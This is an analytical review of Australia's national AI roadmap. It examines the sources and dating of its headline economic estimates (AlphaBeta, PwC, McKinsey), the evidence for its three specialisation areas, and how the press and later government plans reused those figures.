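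The $315 billion is therefore a ten-year total that depends on Australia catching up. The roadmap's figures on health spending imply an economy of $1.8 trillion, in which a gap of 3.8 percentage points would be worth only about $68 billion a year. The $315 billion is also a gross figure, because AlphaBeta did not subtract the economic activity that digital technology would displace.

The estimate also covers more than AI. AlphaBeta defines digital innovation to include everything from AI and robots to personal computers and internet connections, and gives no separate amount for AI. Another estimate in the roadmap suggests that AI's share could be fairly small. The consultancy McKinsey expected digital technologies to contribute $140 billion to $250 billion to Australia's GDP by 2025, including $30 billion to $60 billion from automation, or a little under a quarter. Hajkowicz and colleagues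 class automation as a subset of AI, so the share for all AI would be higher.

The roadmap also dates the $315 billion inconsistently. The quick facts and the economics chapter say "by 2028", but the chapter on everyday uses of AI says "over the period 2020 – 2030". AlphaBeta's estimate covers a decade ending in 2028, so the second date is wrong. The first is right, but readers could easily mistake the ten-year total for a yearly gain.

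### Two figures for the world

The $22.17 trillion is converted from a US-dollar estimate by PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017) reports the original estimate that AI would raise global GDP in 2030 by 14 per cent, or US$15.7 trillion. The two amounts imply that the team valued the Australian dollar at about 70.8 US cents. Hajkowicz and colleagues give neither the US amount nor the exchange rate, and their extra digit makes the figure look more precise than PwC's. They date the study to 2019, but PwC (2018) says it came out in June 2017.

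PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes its results as the potential "size of the economic prize", not as a forecast of growth. PwC compared a model of the world economy with AI to a baseline in which population, capital and technology grew steadily. It warned that the baseline already included the average pace of past technological change, and that it was hard to tell how far AI would add to that pace rather than maintain it. If AI mostly replaced the fading effect of older technologies, growth might not speed up.

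Marshall gives no source for the $13 trillion, but it matches an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. Harvard Business Review describes a simulation in which five technologies, including computer vision and advanced machine learning, could add $13 trillion to global GDP by 2030. CSIRO was already using the figure in September 2019, when its *Our billion dollar AI opportunity* promoted the D61+ LIVE conference with a sentence almost identical to one in the foreword.

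The foreword also gives McKinsey's figure of $13 trillion without specifying that it is in US dollars. According to the roadmap's notes, all amounts are in Australian dollars unless otherwise specified, so a reader would take the figure as Australian and find it 41 per cent below PwC's $22.17 trillion. At the roadmap's own exchange rate, McKinsey's figure comes to about $18.4 trillion, which is 17 per cent below PwC's, so the two consultancies disagreed much less than the roadmap makes it seem.

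| | AlphaBeta | PwC | McKinsey Global Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A$315 billion | US$15.7 trillion | US$13 trillion |
| Place | Australia | World | World |
| Technology | All digital innovation | AI | Five AI-related technologies |
| Period | Ten-year total to 2028 | Extra GDP in 2030 | Extra GDP by 2030 |
| Allowance for losses | None | Compares with steady growth | Subtracts competition effects and transition costs |

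Adding these figures together would be misleading, because the global estimates already include Australia and two of them measure much the same thing. Dividing one by another to find Australia's share of the gains would be just as misleading. The three consultancies all expected large gains, each under assumptions it chose itself.

### The case for specialising

Hajkowicz and colleagues write that there is "much evidence" that technological specialisation increases growth, especially in advanced economies. They cite five works and describe two. In 1996, Pianta and Meliciani studied 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, from 1975 to 1990 and found "a general positive relationship" between how specialised countries were in technology and how fast their economies grew. In 2004, Jungmittag studied the countries of the European Union from 1969 to 1998 and found that specialising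 in research-intensive industries, particularly "leading-edge industries", contributed significantly to growth.

The reasoning is old and fairly uncontroversial. A country that concentrates on one field can make better products at lower cost, so others find it hard to compete.

But neither study is about AI, and the more recent data are from 1998. The studies can support the general idea that specialised countries grow faster, but they don't show which uses of AI a government should back. They also don't show that governments choose well. Countries often become specialised because their companies happened to succeed at something, without anyone planning it.

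Hajkowicz and colleagues report nothing from the other three works, so these add little to the roadmap. Judging by its title, a 2018 study of "key enabling technologies" and growth in European regions comes closest to AI. Pianta or Meliciani co-wrote two of the three, so the five works are not entirely independent of one another.

Hajkowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the main danger is specialising in the wrong field. Consumers may want something else by the time the technology is ready, or another country may develop it first. They suggest that a "targeted, adaptive and balanced" strategy could manage this risk, but do not say how the government would recognise a bad choice or when it should abandon one.

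The two case studies support different conclusions. In Pittsburgh, after most of the steel mills closed, the US government backed a move into steel technology, and by 2010 the city had ten steel research centres. Cambridge in England had no such plan. Its university left academics largely free to follow their own interests, and by 2000 the area had more than 1,200 high-tech firms employing 36,000 people. The Cambridge example is meant to show that unplanned growth can work extremely well, which is a fair point but weakens the case for choosing areas in advance. Only the Cambridge account cites sources.

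### Testing health against the three criteria

Hajkowicz and colleagues chose areas where Australia was already strong, where AI could solve big problems at home and where the country could export the solutions. They discuss each area under those three headings.

The domestic problem in health is easy to establish. Australia spent $181 billion on healthcare in 2016–17, about 10 per cent of its economy, and spending was growing by 4.7 per cent a year after inflation. The median wait for a place in residential aged care rose from 84 days in 2016 to 121 days in 2018. Most of these figures come from government agencies. They show that the health system was under pressure, but not that AI would relieve it. For example, the shortage of aged care places may result more from a lack of buildings and staff than from problems AI could solve.

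The roadmap also contains a plain mistake about ageing. In the chapter on everyday uses of AI, Hajkowicz and colleagues say that more than 3.8 million Australians are over 80, but in the health chapter they give 3.8 million as the number aged 65 and over. Both could be true only if almost nobody in Australia was between 65 and 80. The health chapter's figure is the believable one, so the mistake doesn't undermine the argument for choosing this area.

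The evidence of existing strength is a list of promising projects, including the bionic eye, an implant that can restore some sight, and a system that helps trauma staff at a Melbourne hospital make decisions. The roadmap says these are only a few examples. It describes the relevant strength as comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at something than other countries are. A list of Australian projects can't show that without a similar look at other countries, such as Canada or Israel. The best-known result in the health chapter, an AI system that matched 21 dermatologists at identifying skin cancer, came from Stanford University in the United States.

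The team could have used a comparison from AlphaBeta. Among the eight countries with the most citations in computer science and AI, Australia had the largest share of papers that other researchers cited, at 54.8 per cent for 2013 to 2015. This would have supported the roadmap's claims about Australian research in general, but would not have helped the team choose between health and other areas.

For exports, Hajkowicz and colleagues cite AlphaBeta's forecast of a $140 billion to $190 billion global market by 2028 for precision healthcare, which uses linked health data to tailor treatment. They also cite a forecast of $521.22 billion for digital healthcare by 2024. The title of that source gives $379 billion, presumably in US dollars, which implies an exchange rate of 72.7 US cents rather than the 70.8 used for PwC's figure. The bigger weakness is that both forecasts cover what the whole world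 might spend and don't estimate how much of it Australian companies could win against much larger American and Chinese rivals.

### Cities and natural resources

The case for cities has better evidence of exports. Hajkowicz and colleagues report that the Adelaide company Cohda Wireless supplied equipment for more than 60 per cent of the world's trials of technology that lets vehicles communicate with each other and with roads. Sydney's system for coordinating traffic lights had been in use for 40 years and had spread to 27 countries. The Cohda figure rests partly on the company's own website, but foreign customers are still better evidence of an advantage than a promising prototype. The domestic problems are also large, and include road crashes that cost an estimated $27 billion a year. Hajkowicz and colleagues concede that South Korea, Germany and the United States are ahead on automated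 cars, and suggest that Australia look for a niche.

Natural resources was arguably the area where Australia was already strongest. Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue were running driverless trucks in Western Australia, and five global mining companies had licensed CSIRO's automation technology for underground coal mines. The area also had clear problems to solve, such as herbicide-resistant weeds and gold ore grades that had fallen from about 30 grams a tonne in the late 1800s to about 3.

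Yet this is the only area without a market forecast for AI or digital technology. The authors instead cite the expected growth in world food production and the $90 billion revenue of Australia's mining equipment and services industry, most of which has nothing to do with AI. They didn't lack a forecast, because the AlphaBeta report that they used for health and cities had two suitable ones:

| Area | Markets in AlphaBeta's report | Global revenue in 2028 | Asia-Pacific revenue in 2028 | Cited in the roadmap |
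|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Precision healthcare | $140–190 billion | $30–50 billion | Yes |
| Cities | Urban management; cyber-physical security | $50–70 billion | $15–25 billion | Yes |
| Natural resources | Digital agriculture; smart exploration and production | $50–100 billion | $15–40 billion | No |

Natural resources looks at least as promising as cities on these figures. Leaving the figures out was probably an oversight, since they would have helped the authors' case.

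### A choice without a scorecard

Hajkowicz and colleagues do not give scores for the three areas, the weight of each criterion or the names of any areas they rejected. Without the rejected areas, it is hard to tell whether the criteria affected the choice. Education, finance and defence might all have met the same criteria.

The roadmap's three areas may have come from AlphaBeta's report, which had already picked eight opportunities for Australia from "a much longer list" after research and discussions with experts from Data61 and elsewhere. Five of the eight fit neatly into the three areas. The others were supply chain integrity, data-driven government and legal informatics, and the roadmap does not explain why none of them became an area. The team may have reached a similar answer independently, but five of the roadmap's authors were from AlphaBeta, so the earlier list probably influenced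 the choice.

AlphaBeta's criteria were close to the roadmap's, but AlphaBeta also asked whether each opportunity was likely to materialise within a decade, given how mature the technology was. Hajkowicz and colleagues had no such test, although they were proposing a path to 2030 and acknowledged that fully automated cars still needed scientific breakthroughs.

The areas are also very broad for a strategy of specialisation. They cover hospitals, disability services, construction, transport, electricity, water, farming, mining and conservation. A government could fund almost any civilian AI project under one of the three. This breadth lowers the risk of backing the wrong field, but gives up much of the benefit that the studies of specialisation describe.

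The roadmap describes its choice of areas as "an early and emerging analysis" and says they are expected to be refined as more is learned about Australia's capabilities. This description is reasonable. The three areas are sensible suggestions, but the analysis would be a poor basis for refusing to fund a good project in another field.

### How the press and later governments used it

Some of the press coverage was sceptical. Information Age's *Australia needs 161,000 AI specialists by 2030* called the roadmap full of "heady projections and aspirational forecasts", and reported experts' warnings that Australia was well behind in building an AI industry. iTnews' headline, *Data61's new roadmap touts AI as national panacea*, was sharper, though the article also gave Data61's three reasons for choosing the areas.

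Critics considered the roadmap too optimistic, but it gave reasons for its optimism. Australia's productivity growth over the previous ten years had been about half its 30-year average, and the roadmap argued that a technology with uses in almost every industry could help to reverse the decline. It qualified its claims with "could" and "potentially", and its chart of growth by decade has question marks over the "AI enabled" 2020s. But the critics were right about the headline numbers, which appear in the quick facts without the assumptions behind them.

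Some accounts soon stopped crediting those numbers to their sources. CSIRO's *AI for health infrastructure and natural resources key to Australia's future prosperity* (2019) opens with the $22.17 trillion and does not name PwC in that sentence. Information Age presented both that figure and the $315 billion as the roadmap's own forecasts. At an event held by CEDA, the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, described the Australian figure as the opportunity from using more "ethical machine-learning based systems", although AlphaBeta had estimated the gain from digital technology of every kind. CSIRO was more careful in *Seizing the AI opportunity in Australia*, which credits AlphaBeta and Data61 and keeps the reference to digital technologies.

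The government kept using the $315 billion figure. It appears in *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* (2020), a discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources that also adopts Data61's definition of AI. In *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), the department credited the figure to AlphaBeta and wrote that digital technologies could add "up to" that amount. In the plan's foreword, the industry minister, Christian Porter, wrote that AI could contribute more than $20 trillion to the global economy by 2030, without naming a source. That may be the roadmap's $22.17 trillion rounded down.

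The three areas had less influence on the structure of the plan, whose four themes were business adoption, talent, national challenges and responsible AI. Porter singled out resources and medical products, which overlap with two of the roadmap's areas, but he took them, along with space, from the government's manufacturing strategy.

The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) later produced an estimate for AI alone. ATSE (2025) calculated that AI could add up to $160–235 billion to the Australian economy in 2034 if the government followed the academy's proposals. This is a single year's gain, so it does not update AlphaBeta's ten-year total.
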